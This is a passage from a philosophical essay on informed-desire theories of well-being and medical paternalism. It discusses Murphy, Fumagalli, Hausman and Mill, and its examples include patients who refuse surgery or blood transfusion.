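We ordinarily distinguish persuasion from brainwashing partly by whether the influence leads people to the truth. These theories say that there is no independent truth about what to desire ultimately, so that test is unavailable for ultimate desires. Suppose a hermit's memoir contains no false statements but makes most of its readers lose interest in their friends. Being fully informed seems to require reading it. Afterwards, the reader will say that it helped her see more clearly, and her friends will say that it damaged her. We might reject any influence that could just as easily have convinced her of the opposite view. But that test would also count against people's attachment to the town they happened to be born in, which few of them consider a defect.

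Defenders can reply that a theory may be useful without deciding every case. The word "bald" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. All the sculptor's plausible idealised selves would want him to have a painkiller that worked and had no side effects, and none would want him to drink poison. Defenders can say that what these selves agree on is good for him, and that where they disagree there is no fact about what is good for him. This is reasonable for the painkiller but less satisfying for the operation, which is the choice that made him want to consult an ideal self.

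Treating this choice as a search for an answer is also too passive. Suppose we tell the sculptor that he should do whatever he would do if fully informed, and that he is now fully informed. He still has to decide. He can't predict his decision and then follow the prediction, because he has nothing to base it on until he decides. A theory based on desires partly avoids this problem, because people often want things without deciding to. But the sculptor already has strong desires on both sides. According to this objection, he has to settle what kind of life he stands for, and by choosing he partly makes himself into someone for whom the choice is right.

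This can't mean that any choice is as good as another. If the patient refused the operation because he thought his hands would recover without it, he would be wrong. But once he has corrected his factual mistakes, a theorist who insists that one idealised self already has the right answer needs to explain what made that answer right before the patient chose.

### Settling for less than full information

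Murphy notes that critics raised similar objections to Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Some said these people were too detached from ordinary life to choose anything, and others asked why an imaginary agreement should bind real people. Murphy responds, in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, by dropping the imaginary self and defining a person's good by the desires she actually has.

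This is more plausible if we count only ultimate desires. Our patient wants to avoid surgery only as a way of staying alive, so accepting it can still serve what she actually wants. According to Sobel, the philosopher Donald Hubin treats disappointment similarly. If the man hates the fishing village when he gets there, this is a sign that he never wanted it for its own sake. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) favours the desires a person identifies with most strongly, because the ends by which we judge her life should not be completely alien to her. Enoch asks these philosophers why only some actual desires should count, and thinks they face the same challenge as the theorists who idealise.

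Murphy's simple desire theory avoids most of the difficulties about ideal selves, but it doesn't help someone whose desires are too narrow. The monk who knew only his monastery might have loved gardening. If he has no actual desire that gardening would satisfy, the theory implies that he misses nothing by never trying it. We could say he has a general desire for a satisfying life, which gardening would serve. But nearly everyone has that desire, and it is so vague that to tell what would fulfil it, we would need to know what he would find satisfying if he tried it. That brings back much of what the theory was meant to avoid.

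Fumagalli takes a middle position by relying on preferences that people can actually form from accurate information. He answers the objection that nobody can work out such preferences by pointing to evidence economists can collect. They can ask participants factual questions to check that they understand a choice, track their eye movements to see which options they looked at, and find out which choices they would make again.

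He also accepts a range where he can't find an exact figure. Suppose our patient values life with her disease at 0.8 when the doctor words the question one way and at 0.97 when he words it another way. We can conclude that she would accept an operation that kills fewer than 3 per cent of patients and refuse one that kills more than 20 per cent. Between those figures, her preferences give no definite answer. Fumagalli thinks such gaps reflect how complicated welfare is, and that rival theories also have difficult cases.

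Daniel Hausman thinks that informed preferences are at most evidence of what is good for people. He objects that finding out what someone would prefer is not the same as finding out what is good for her. Fumagalli answers that it is hard to tell whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without some theory of what welfare is. Asking for such a theory is fair, but it doesn't show that welfare consists in preferences. We also need some idea of what temperature is to use a thermometer, even though temperature isn't the reading on it.

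Fumagalli's main positive argument is that people tend to do better by satisfying informed preferences than uninformed ones. Enoch could ask what "better" means here. If it means better by some standard apart from preference, informed preferences only help people to meet that standard. If it means that people achieve more of their own goals, Murphy can say the same about satisfying actual ultimate desires. Fumagalli's position is the most practical of the three, because a doctor or an economist could use it now. But it doesn't fully explain why a preference begins to determine someone's good once she has enough information, or how much is enough.

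### When a patient says no

Some economists fear that anyone who accepts a theory like Fumagalli's will end up interfering with people's choices for their own good. The fear is understandable, because if a doctor believes his patient would want surgery if she understood it, he may feel that he is helping her get what she wants by ignoring what she says.

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a case in which this reasoning works. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is only possible, not certain, and the man is an adult in his right mind, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. The bystander may act on a guess about what the man would want if he knew the danger only when there is no chance to tell him about it.

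A doctor can usually show patients the facts before overriding their refusal, and if they still refuse, he should be less confident that they are making a mistake. Suppose that 100 patients refuse an operation, 90 because they exaggerate the danger and 10 because they don't much mind the disease. Before he talks to them, the doctor can be 90 per cent sure that a given patient's refusal is a mistake. He then shows them all the surgical record, and 80 of the frightened patients change their minds. Of the 20 who still refuse, 10 aren't making a mistake. If he forced surgery on all 20, he would be wrong about half the time, even if force itself did no harm.

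Force would do harm. A patient may prefer surgery to living with her disease, yet prefer living with her disease to having surgery forced on her. If we describe the options as finely as Harsanyi recommends, chosen surgery and forced surgery are different outcomes, and we can infer little about her attitude to the second from her informed preference for the first. Other patients who heard that she had been forced might also avoid the hospital.

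The law in many countries protects a patient's refusal of treatment even when it is probably bad for her. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain prevents her from understanding the relevant information, remembering it for long enough, weighing it or communicating a decision. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. If she does lack it, others must decide in her best interests and consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. An estimate of her idealised preference is useful in this case because she can't make the decision herself. Using it to replace a decision that she can make would be much harder to justify.

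Capacity can be difficult to judge, because panic or depression may prevent someone from weighing her options, yet many depressed people can still make decisions about their treatment. If a patient's refusal seems to come from despair, her doctors should treat the despair urgently and, where her illness allows, give her time before they take the refusal as final. This helps her make the decision herself, rather than assuming that an imaginary healthy version of her has already agreed.

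Suppose a doctor knew for certain what a competent patient would want if she were fully informed. On Harsanyi's view, he would know what was good for her, but not whether he was entitled to impose it. Someone can accept Harsanyi's theory and still believe that people have a right to make their own mistakes about their own bodies. Supporting seat belt laws is likewise compatible with thinking that only actual desires matter. What the doctor may do depends on what people owe one another, who should have the power to decide, and what happens when those with power are wrong.

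These questions are especially pressing for the man who refuses blood because he believes a transfusion would keep him from his dead wife. His doctors can check that he understands he will die, that nobody is pressuring him, and that he still refuses when he is calm and alone. They can tell him about any treatment that doesn't use blood. If they gave him a transfusion because his informed self would want one, they would be assuming that his religion was false and intervening on his body on that assumption. Their theory of what is good for him would not give them the right to do that, even if they were correct about the afterlife.
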